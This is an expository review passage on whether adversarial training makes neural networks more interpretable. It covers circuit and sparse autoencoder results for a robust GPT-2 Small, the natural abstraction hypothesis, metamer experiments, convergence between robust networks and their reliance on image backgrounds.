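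Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering the eighth block of layers. Each autoencoder represented the 768-dimensional activations with 12,288 possible features, of which an average of 32 were active per token. The table gives the main results, with reconstruction errors averaged over three autoencoders per model and feature counts taken from one.

| Measure | Standard | Robust | Change |
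|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 1.1601 | 1.1293 | −2.65% |
| Features active on the task | 1,612 | 1,196 | −26% |
| Features covering 90% of the estimated effect on the answer | 343 | 276 | −20% |

The robust model used fewer features on the task with all three autoencoders, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky autoencoder training run. But the most important features made up about the same share of the active ones in both models (21% and 23%), so the robust model didn't rely on a more concentrated part of its smaller set.

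The lower reconstruction error is harder to interpret. Elimadi also measured how the activations varied, without an autoencoder, and found that variance fell off faster from the most to the least important directions in the robust models. He says this confirms that robust representations are simpler. It also supports the other explanation for the ResNet-18 result, that robust activations are easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer directions, whether or not they have less superposition. The 2.65% drop is also small, and he cites evidence that better reconstruction does not reliably make autoencoders more useful for interpretation.

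### Circuit size depends on the faithfulness required

A model with fewer active features might still combine them in a complicated way. Elimadi therefore also looked for circuits, the parts of a network that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. He described GPT-2 Small as a graph with 156 nodes. Of these, 144 are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 are blocks that process each token separately. The graph has 32,491 edges, which carry signals between the nodes. To find a circuit, he used edge attribution patching:

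1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted copy in which the two names are swapped, and run the model on both.
2. For each edge, use gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if the edge carried the signal from the corrupted prompt instead.
3. Keep the k edges with the largest estimated effects. Run the model with the original signals on those edges and the corrupted signals on all the others.
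4. Compute how much of the original behaviour returns.

If Y is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect name, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupted})}{Y(\text{original})-Y(\text{corrupted})}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the correct name, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on the corrupted prompt. Elimadi tried a fixed list of circuit sizes and recorded the first one to reach each level.

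| Faithfulness | Edges needed: standard | Edges needed: robust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed fewer edges only at the two highest levels. Elimadi counts a set of edges as a circuit only from 85% upwards, so by his definition the robust model's circuit was never larger. At 85%, the circuits were the same size even though the robust model used 26% fewer features, so the number of active features is a poor guide to circuit size.

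The large gaps at 90% and 95% depend on small differences in faithfulness, as the values behind them show.

| Edges kept | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With 2,000 edges, the standard model's circuit missed the 90% level by only 0.01. The robust model's circuit passed 95% at that size but fell back to 92% with 4,000 edges. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard one 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one. The robust model was still ahead at every size from 1,000 to 16,000 edges, so its advantage doesn't depend only on the levels Elimadi chose.

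The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in all four robust models that passed his checks for accuracy and robustness. But he compared all four with the same standard model, so anything unusual about that model would affect every comparison. A second pair of models, trained on a different collection of text, gives more independent support. In that pair, the standard model needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the robust one needed 1,000 and 2,000.

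Elimadi searched for circuits once per model, using 200 prompts, and did not test how much the results would change with other prompts or another run of standard training. On a second task, completing a range of years with a later year, the robust model again needed fewer edges for 95% faithfulness (2,000 against 8,000). However, it was worse at the task, and weaker behaviour may take fewer edges to reproduce.

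The comparison covers one small language model and one kind of attack, so it is weak evidence about image classifiers. Even in this model, a person would have to understand about 1,000 edges to explain, with 90% faithfulness, how it picks the right name. Adversarial training may make such a circuit smaller, but not small enough to understand by reading its parts.

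## Does the argument from these benefits to natural concepts go through?

The benefits of adversarial training would matter most if they all arose because robust networks learn concepts people already use. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on robustness, argues similarly that robust models should be more aligned with human vision and therefore easier to interpret. Whether this follows depends on what makes a concept natural and on whether more mundane explanations would predict the same benefits.

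### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that some concepts are natural because of how the world is structured. An abstraction is a summary that throws away most details of a system but keeps what helps to predict things elsewhere. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox you need only its angle of rotation. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence* divides Wentworth's hypothesis into three claims:

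1. Abstractability: the information about a system that matters far away from it has far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: people use these low-dimensional summaries in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of learners would come to use the same summaries.

Learners with different experience can still end up with different concepts. In Wentworth's example, a culture that has never encountered snow probably has no concept of it, but its members would immediately recognise it as a thing if they went somewhere snowy.

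Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of the idea exact. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as measurements of two separate regions of a gas, and let Λ be a variable that summarises them. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies mediation,

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

and redundancy,

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\tau,\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\tau$$

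where H is the remaining uncertainty and τ is a small error. Mediation means that once you know Λ, one observation tells you nothing more about the other. Redundancy means that either observation alone reveals Λ, at least approximately. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both conditions. Each region has the same temperature, and apart from that, the molecules in one region tell you almost nothing about those in another.

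Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable satisfying mediation determines every variable satisfying redundancy. This is because a redundant variable contains only information that both observations share, and the mediator must contain all of that information. The theorem also holds approximately when the variables only approximately satisfy these conditions. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which outcome was more common in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

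Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has an internal variable that explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. If the first agent's variable is a natural latent, it must be a function of the second agent's variable, so a translation exists. No other kind of variable guarantees this, because the second agent might have used X₁ or X₂ as its variable, so the first agent's variable has to be recoverable from each of them alone.

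The transfer and interpretability benefits of robust representations do not prove that real learners converge on natural latents. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that many learners use similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. Learners could use similar abstractions even if that description is wrong.

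### Natural, human-usable and useful

A feature is natural if many different learners converge on it, human-usable if people can recognise it and work with it, and useful if it transfers to new tasks. These properties are easy to confuse, but a feature can have one without the others.

Non-robust features are natural to some extent, but people can't use them. In another version of their relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by attacks on the ResNet-50, which suggests that different architectures tend to pick up the same invisible patterns. This convergence may be narrow, however, because all the networks learned from labelled photographs. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful under other training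 methods.

Traditional Polynesian navigation shows that a concept can be human-usable without being natural in the strong sense. Its concepts worked well for the sailors who used them, but modern sailors find them hard to understand, and traditional navigators have the same difficulty with modern concepts. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* responds that navigators may choose from a limited set of natural abstractions according to their tools and goals. This weaker version of the hypothesis, which the essay credits to John Maxwell, allows several natural ways to describe the same thing. Under this version, a robust network could learn natural concepts that differ from the ones people use.

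Features can also be useful for transfer without being usable by humans. On sharp photographs of birds and pets, a standard ResNet-50 transferred better than a robust one trained with a perturbation budget of 3, although the standard network's units are much harder to visualise.

### The argument and its premises

The case for natural concepts can be put as follows:

1. Robust features are stable under small changes that people ignore.
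2. Robust networks transfer better, and are easier to visualise, attribute and edit with.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that robust features are closer to natural concepts.
4. Therefore, adversarial training probably moves a network towards natural concepts.

Premise 1 is roughly true by design, but the stability is far from complete. Even the robust ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues tested misclassified many images under attack that it had otherwise classified correctly. The changes allowed in adversarial training also differ from the ones people ignore. For example, a change within an ℓ2 budget of 3 could erase a small mark that a birdwatcher relies on, and adversarial training would then teach the network to ignore that mark.

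Robust and non-robust features may not be cleanly separate either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that non-robust features in standard networks respond to small patterns that are typically entangled with larger, more interpretable ones. For instance, a unit might respond both to a dog's ear and to a faint texture that usually accompanies it. If so, adversarial training might remove the response to the texture and leave the response to the ear, a concept the standard network already had.

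Premise 2 needs several qualifications. The transfer advantage is large mainly for small or blurry images. People predicted the responses of robust units better than those of standard units from synthetic images, but not from photographs. Gains in attribution fidelity were small in the most recent test, and the studies of rule editing did not compare robust networks with standard ones.

The four benefits are also not independent pieces of evidence. Feature visualisation, input gradients and image editing all rely on derivatives with respect to the pixels, so anything that makes those derivatives less noisy will improve all three, whatever concepts the network has. This improvement may not require much robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that networks trained with a small perturbation budget had interpretable gradients and about the same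 accuracy as standard networks, but were not highly robust.

### Would robustness lead a network to natural concepts?

Premise 3 needs a reason why robustness should favour natural concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell offer one. A natural latent contains everything that each observation reveals on its own, so they expect that systems whose reasoning must be robust to individual inputs will track natural latents.

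But this kind of robustness differs from the kind that adversarial training provides, and the two can favour opposite features. A natural latent can still be inferred when one observation is missing entirely, whereas adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny changes that may affect every pixel.

If a camera adds a faint grid to every photograph of one class, changing each value by one brightness level, the grid is highly redundant because any large enough patch reveals it. But in a 224-by-224 colour image its ℓ2 size is only √150,528/255, or about 1.5, so an attacker with a budget of 3 can erase it. If instead a 10-by-10 square in one corner is black in one class and white in the other, the square isn't redundant, because no other part of the image reveals its colour. Changing that colour has an ℓ2 size of √300, or about 17, so the same attacker can't do it. Adversarial training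 would therefore discard the grid and keep the square, while a learner that selects for redundancy would do the reverse.

The theorem also concerns agents that model how their observations arise. An image classifier only has to predict a label, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. At most, natural latents suggest by analogy that robust networks might learn natural concepts.

### A smoother function

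A simpler explanation is that adversarial training regularises the network, making its output change less abruptly as the image changes. For a small ℓ2 budget, the loss under attack is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2$$

This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steep gradients. That penalty alone could explain why gradient ascent has to change the image visibly.

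The visible changes may look like fur or fins because the network has to separate categories that people chose, much as in Srinivas and colleagues' account of perceptually aligned gradients. Smoothness alone does not explain the resemblance. The network could produce these changes without organising the world as people do.

If smoothness is the cause, other ways of achieving it should bring similar benefits. Kaur and colleagues found that randomised smoothing brought similar benefits for gradients. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) trained networks to keep their attributions stable and found that the networks also became robust. Their feature visualisations resembled those of adversarially trained networks, though the comparison was by eye. Another regulariser in the same comparison, IG-Norm, did not produce such features, so not every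 regulariser has this effect.

Ganz and colleagues likewise made networks more robust by training them to have aligned gradients. These results suggest a common cause but don't identify it. Either smoothness or a shift towards natural concepts could improve both robustness and interpretability.

### Simpler but not more natural

Adversarial training may instead help by discarding features. This alone would not count against natural concepts, since every abstraction discards information. The argument depends on which information the network loses. A natural abstraction drops details that don't help predict anything far away, while adversarial training drops patterns that an attacker can change with a small perturbation.

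A bird's species predicts its song, its diet and where it nests, so a model that learns natural abstractions should keep the small marks that identify the species. A robust network may lose these marks because they cover only a few pixels. Its features would then be simpler and more useful for blurry images, but no more natural.

This explanation accounts well for the effect of resolution on transfer. It also fits the robust language model that Elimadi studied, which used fewer features on its task. It fits less well with Bereska and colleagues' finding that the deepest layers of a CIFAR-10 network gained features under adversarial training.

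### Human likeness from the designer

Someone has to choose the norm and the budget, and that choice may put some human likeness into the network by hand. Ilyas and colleagues' analysis of two Gaussian clouds shows how. The clouds have centres μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. For small enough budgets, adversarial training learns the right centres but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+cI+\sqrt{c\,\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

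where c generally grows with the budget. Suppose the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the centres are equally far apart in both. The classifier weights each direction by the distance between the centres divided by the variance, so standard training gives the second direction 100 times as much weight as the first. If c = 0.1, the learned variances are about 1.19 and 0.137, and the ratio falls to about 9. The second direction is as informative as before. It loses weight because the ℓ2 norm treats all directions alike, and the researchers chose that norm.

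Ilyas and colleagues called such a norm a "human-selected notion of similarity" and concluded that robust and interpretable models will require building human priors into training. Tsipras and colleagues had similarly suggested that the right set of perturbations could encode the right prior. If so, a robust network ignores the same faint patterns as people partly because its designers trained it to. Santurkar and colleagues' horse and zebra networks support this view, because they differed only in the norm.

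A norm contains very little information about human vision. It may explain why a network ignores faint patterns, but it does not explain why insect legs appear in the visualisations. Most of what appears there must come from the photographs and labels.

*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* agrees that training needs human priors, but denies that non-robust features refute the hypothesis. It blames the training data, which lack many of the concepts people use, and notes that people learn from moving scenes instead of still pictures. Networks trained on richer data might converge on human concepts without adversarial training. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since its supporters could blame the data whenever networks failed to converge.

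### Bugs or features?

The dispute over the nature of adversarial examples also bears on the argument. Preetum Nakkiran distinguished two possibilities: they might be "bugs", which exploit flaws in the classifier unrelated to the real classes, or "features", which exploit patterns that help predict the label.

Both readings explain why robustness and interpretability tend to go together. If adversarial examples are bugs, regularisation could remove the flaws and also make the network easier to interpret. If they are features, the patterns that attackers exploit may be mostly the ones that people can't read, so removing them would improve both robustness and interpretability. The link between the two therefore doesn't favour either reading. The loss of accuracy from adversarial training doesn't either, because a strong regulariser could also reduce accuracy.

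Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments are much better evidence, because their results are hard to explain if the perturbations exploit only flaws. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that behave like pure bugs, but he had to add a term to the attack's objective to get them. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues accept that bugs such as overfitting to a finite sample can also make networks vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis instead favour superposition as the explanation.

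The evidence strongly suggests that image classifiers learn some useful features that people cannot interpret. If so, people may never be able to explain a standard network fully in terms of familiar concepts. But this doesn't show that the features left after removing the uninterpretable ones are natural. Removing uninterpretable features raises the share of interpretable ones even if the network learns no new concepts.

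### What each explanation predicts

More demonstrations of the same benefits won't separate these explanations, but they make different predictions about other things.

| Explanation | Agreement with human perception | Agreement between independently trained robust models | Reliance on the object or its background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to natural concepts | Rises even for changes unlike those in training, such as a new viewpoint | High across norms, architectures and training methods | Shifts towards the object, if the network learns the concept behind the label |
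| Smoother function | Rises about as much with any equally effective smoothing method | Also high between robust models and other equally smooth ones | No consistent shift |
| Simpler features | Rises for coarse images and falls where fine detail matters | No higher than between standard models trained on blurred images | May shift towards large areas of background colour |
| Human likeness from the norm | Depends strongly on the norm and budget | High with the same norm, lower across norms | Depends on which region the norm makes harder to change |

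Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest one way to test agreement with people. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class c with high confidence:

$$\{x:\;p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

If the network shares the human concept of a cat, its "cat" region should contain roughly the images that people would call cats. Robustness should make this region smaller. In a simple model with D pixel values, the squared distance from a random image to a region with d dimensions is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the region's size. For CIFAR-sized images, where D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for a region with few dimensions but about 50 for one that extends in every dimension. A network can therefore keep other images far from its "cat" region only if that region has few enough dimensions.

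Even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested remained far from human concepts when compared by number of dimensions. A region can also have the right number of dimensions and still contain the wrong images, so people need to look at samples from it too.

Agreement between models also needs a careful comparison, because two networks that stored only a colour thumbnail of each image would agree perfectly without sharing any interesting concepts. The most informative comparison would be between robust models trained with different norms and on different data, with standard models trained on blurred images as a control.

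Reliance on the object rather than the background is the least direct test of naturalness, because a background can also be a natural concept. A network that recognises ducks by the water around them mistakenly treats water as evidence for ducks, but its concept of water may be excellent. A network with entirely natural concepts could make the same mistake if the ducks in its training photographs were usually on water.

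## Do robust models agree with people and with one another when tested directly?

Researchers can test a network's concepts without new tasks or pictures of single units. They can take images that the network treats as alike and check whether people and other networks do too. They can also put an object against an unusual background and check whether the network still recognises it.

### Images that a network treats as the same

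A representation has far fewer entries than the image has input values, so a vast number of images must share almost the same representation. If the network used human concepts, a person should see the same kind of object in all of them. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested this with model metamers, images that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a given photograph. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to a person.

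The researchers made metamers by representation inversion without regularisation, changing white noise until it produced the same activations in a chosen layer as a photograph, to within a set tolerance. The activations had to match far more closely than those of two random photographs, and the network had to assign the metamer to the same class as the photograph. Volunteers then sorted each metamer into one of 16 object categories, where guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

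Feather and colleagues first tested ten standard vision networks. People easily recognised metamers from the early layers, which look much like the original photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance by the final layers, although the networks still classified the metamers as well as they did the photographs. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, and so did networks trained on Stylized ImageNet to rely less on texture. So neither training with labels nor a preference for texture seems to cause the mismatch between people and networks.

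### How much adversarial training helps

People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained vision networks significantly more often than those of standard networks, with clear gains in the deep layers. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. In every robust network, though, people still recognised late-layer metamers less reliably than natural photographs. The remaining gap is probably larger than the measured one, because people choosing among only 16 categories can beat chance even on badly distorted images.

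A metamer differs from its photograph far more than any perturbation used in training. The improvement fits the idea that robust features are closer to natural concepts, which predicts that models will agree with people even on changes much larger than those they were trained on. But simpler features would also explain it, since people could recognise many metamers of a network that stored only a coarse thumbnail of each image. Feather and colleagues note that a network that copied its input would pass their test perfectly.

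The results give less support to the explanation that adversarial training merely makes a network smoother. If that were right, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and metamer recognisability did correlate at 0.73 across 26 vision models, but mainly because the adversarially trained models scored higher on both. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

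Two modified versions of AlexNet also show that robustness alone does not determine how human-like a network's features are. LowpassAlexNet filters out fine detail before shrinking its feature maps, while VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often, mostly those from intermediate layers. A network's smoothness could still matter, since attacks test it only close to real photographs, while the search for a metamer begins in noise.

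Feather and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that recognise spoken words. These networks first convert the sound wave into a cochleagram, which represents the energy at each frequency over time, roughly as the inner ear does. Adversarial training on the sound wave made the metamers significantly easier to recognise in four of five networks, and training on perturbations of the cochleagram made them easier still. This supports the explanation that some of the human likeness comes from the designer's choice of perturbation budget, because a budget defined on a model of the ear already contains information about human hearing.

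### Seen from the corner of the eye

Human peripheral vision seems to summarise local textures instead of recording exactly where everything is. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) asked whether robust networks do something similar. Starting from noise, they inverted the representations of photographs in the standard and robust ResNet-50s from Engstrom and colleagues' work on Restricted ImageNet.

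Twelve participants kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while images appeared for a tenth of a second at various distances from it. In one task, they picked the odd one out of three images, with a 33.3% chance of guessing correctly. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and chose which of two peripheral images matched it.

Participants could tell the standard network's images from the original photographs almost perfectly at every distance from the centre of gaze. The robust network's images became harder to tell from the originals farther out, and performance approached chance slightly beyond 30 degrees. Performance fell similarly for texforms, images made with an existing model of peripheral vision. The robust network also classified nearly twice as many texforms correctly as the standard one.

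Some of the similarity to texforms is by design, because Harrington and Deza tuned the texforms before the experiment to be about as distorted as the robust network's images. But the tuning did not determine how performance would change with distance, so the matching decline is still informative. The experiment did not include ordinary blurred photographs, which people might find equally hard to tell from the originals in the periphery.

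These results best fit the explanation that robust features are simpler. A robust network seems to keep the coarse information that people have at the edge of vision, where they recognise objects poorly. At the centre of gaze, where people see detail, its images still look quite different from the originals.

### What several networks have in common

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks, which generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 but did better with those from adversarially trained versions. Across 219 layers of the vision networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Standard networks apparently ignore some changes that matter both to people and to other networks, and Feather and colleagues concluded that adversarial training removes some of this insensitivity.

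If each network has different quirks, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should avoid most of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by generating such images, called metamers, with gradient descent that switched networks every ten steps. They made metamers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, then measured how often roughly 25 other networks gave a metamer the same class as the networks used to make it.

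Metamers from a group of four standard convolutional networks and from a group of three robust ones remained recognisable at the late stage. Lukas and colleagues report an average late-stage accuracy of 42%, compared with less than 20% in most previous experiments. Combining several standard networks therefore brings some of the same benefit as adversarial training. This suggests that standard convolutional networks already share some features that people can recognise, and that adversarial training mainly removes features specific to each network.

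The joint metamers of robust vision transformers looked natural, but other networks recognised them poorly. If robustness led every architecture to the same concepts, these metamers should have been recognised as well as those from robust convolutional networks. However, Lukas and colleagues tested the metamers with other networks and automatic measures of image quality, not with human volunteers. A network can misclassify a slightly unusual image that a person would recognise at once, so people might recognise the transformers' metamers much better.

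### Do robust networks converge on the same features?

In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks trained for the same task learn very similar representations, whatever their architecture or random starting weights. They summed this up as "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". Their evidence came from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and much of it used a measure called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let R hold one network's representations of a set of images, with one row per image and each column shifted to have mean zero, and let R′ hold another network's. Then

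$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\lVert R'^{\top}R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top}R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^{\top}R'\rVert_F}$$

where the subscript F denotes the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA measures how far two networks agree about which pairs of images are alike. It ranges from 0 to 1, and features with high variance dominate it. Suppose each network has two unrelated features, and the networks share only one of them. If the shared feature has nine times the variance of the other, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, even though half of each network's features are its own.

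Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with CKA and three other measures. One of the three lists each image's ten nearest neighbours in each network, then divides the number of images on both lists by the number on either list. If the lists share five images, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers compared networks with the same ℓ2 budget, up to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class version of it, and up to 1 on CIFAR-10.

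On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness by all four measures, although some of the other measures gave lower values than CKA. The earlier result therefore does not depend on using CKA. On the two smaller datasets, only the overlap between nearest neighbours was significantly correlated with robustness, so convergence depends on the training data as well as on robustness.

They found more consistent convergence when they inverted one network's representation of a photograph and gave the resulting image to a second network. Inversion should copy only the features that the first network uses. On all three datasets, more robust networks represented these images more similarly. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) had reported a related result on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, ResNets and VGG networks largely ignored the same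 changes to images, as did two ResNet-18s trained on different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks agreed less in their predictions on ordinary photographs as the perturbation budget rose. Lower accuracy may explain part of this drop, since two networks that are each 76% accurate must agree on at least 52% of images, while two that are each 58% accurate might agree on as few as 16%. The researchers traced the disagreements to the last layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike, so robust networks can have similar features but weigh them differently.

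We would expect greater similarity if robust networks learned natural concepts, but also if they became smoother or kept only coarse features. Klabunde and colleagues compared only networks trained with the ℓ2 norm and did not include standard networks trained on blurred photographs as a control, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Li and colleagues found that robust features stay useful under other training methods. This gives the natural-concepts explanation somewhat better support, since a natural abstraction should not depend on how a network learns. But coarse patterns might be useful under every method just because they are easy to learn.

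### The object or its background?

In one encouraging example, Klabunde and colleagues inverted a photograph of a fish using two robust networks, which added its fins and texture to the new image but left out the dark background. However, in larger tests, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often makes classifiers rely more on backgrounds. They tested 20 robust networks, covering ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and five budgets for each norm.

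One test used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and has versions with the backgrounds replaced. One version takes the new background from another photograph of the same class, and the other takes it from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first to the second, called the background gap, measures how much a network relies on the usual background. For the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

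Another test used Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. Moayeri and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each frozen network, then compared its accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds.

| Test | ℓ2 networks with a larger gap than the standard network | ℓ∞ networks with a larger gap |
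|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The gaps also grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget. A third measure compared how much accuracy fell with noise in the object and with noise in the background. Networks trained with larger ℓ2 budgets were less sensitive to the object relative to the background on both datasets. The ℓ∞ networks showed this pattern on a task with ten broad classes but not on the full 1,000-class ImageNet task.

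### Why a background can be a robust feature

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model that predicts a number from several features. The worst ℓ2 attack increases the model's absolute error by ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, while the worst ℓ∞ attack increases it by ε times the sum of their absolute values. These penalties have the same form as those in Deng and colleagues' theory.

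Suppose one feature comes from the object and another from the background, and both equal the correct answer throughout the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or ½ on each, and make the same predictions. Under an ℓ2 attack, the first model's error grows by ε and the second's by only 0.71ε, so adversarial training favours using the background as well. Under an ℓ∞ attack, both errors grow by ε, so using both features has no advantage. But if the background feature is three times the correct answer, a model can use it alone with a weight of ⅓, and its error under an ℓ∞ attack grows by only 0.33ε. Real backgrounds predict the label less well, so a model that relies on them this way is more robust but less accurate.

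A background's size can protect it in a similar way. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, an attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly can change half of a typical ImageNet input by about three brightness levels, or a hundredth of it by about twenty. The average colour of a large stretch of water is therefore harder to change than that of a small bird. Large regions have no such advantage under the ℓ∞ norm, because the attacker can change every value by the full budget. This difference would help explain why the effect was stronger in the ℓ2 networks.

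Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious feature can make a network more robust. They gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a slight red tint and most images in the other five a slight green one. ResNet-18s trained on these images were more accurate under attack when the tint predicted the class more reliably, provided that the test images had the same tints. Accuracy improved up to four times as much under attack as it did without an attack.

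### How far does adversarial training increase the reliance?

The problem seems to extend beyond pasted backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues tested the networks on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. Robust networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy than standard ones did. On images with ordinary corruptions such as noise or blur, which leave the link between object and background intact, robust and standard networks lost about the same share.

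The ObjectNet result counts against the explanation that robust features are closer to natural concepts, because that explanation predicts better agreement with people when objects are seen from a new viewpoint. However, the robust models' low accuracy might be part of the cause. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) cites earlier work in which more accurate networks relied less on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues adjusted for accuracy by comparing relative losses, but a less accurate standard network might also lose proportionally more on difficult photographs. Standard networks with the same accuracy as the robust ones would make a fairer baseline.

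Standard networks also depend heavily on backgrounds, especially when the object is small. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps and pasted the objects back at different sizes. When the object occupied a sixteenth of the image, a standard ResNet-50 classified 38.62% of the images correctly with the original background and 8.71% with a random one. When it occupied a quarter, the figures were 65.87% and 46.58%. A more accurate vision transformer did no better with small objects on random backgrounds, scoring 7.15%. Adversarial training therefore adds to an existing reliance on backgrounds, and the increase might differ for small objects.

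The effect of ℓ∞ training may depend on how easy the object is to recognise. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers with one feature that always indicates the class and another that usually does. Each feature forms two clusters of points, and they measured how well a feature separates the clusters with

$$m=\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

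where the cluster centres are μ and −μ, and Σ is the covariance within each cluster. With a variance of 1, centres at ±1 give m = 1 and centres at ±2 give m = 4.

When the spurious feature was easier to separate than the true feature and strongly correlated with the class, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could reduce accuracy on test data without the correlation. But ℓ∞ perturbations could increase that accuracy when the correlation was only moderate, or even when it was strong if the true feature was easier to separate. This might explain the mixed results for ℓ∞ networks in Moayeri and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues checked their theory only on synthetic data with two features, partly because nobody has a good way to measure separability in photographs.

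Together with the contrast between norms, the background results favour the explanation that the designer's choice of norm shapes the features. They also fit the explanation that the networks learn simpler features, since the colour of a large background is a very simple feature. A smoother function would not by itself cause a consistent shift towards the background. The results do not prove that the networks' concepts are unnatural, because a background can be a natural concept.

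### Ignoring a change that matters

Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its prediction when the image still shows the same thing. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues described the opposite error, excessive invariance, in which a robust network keeps its prediction when the true class has changed.

In a small black-and-white image of a handwritten 1, with brightness running from 0 to 1, turning eight black pixels white could add a bar at the top and make it a 7. This change has an ℓ2 size of √8, or about 2.83, so adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 would allow it but still label the image "1". If the training set also contains the same image as a real 7, the network is trained to give both answers for it. The network can reduce this conflict by ignoring the bar, but then it no longer distinguishes the two digits as people do.

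Whether this happens depends on the norm as well as the budget. The same change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 would rule it out. But that budget would let an attacker erase a stroke of any length if its brightness is at most 0.3. Neither norm measures whether a change alters the meaning of the image.

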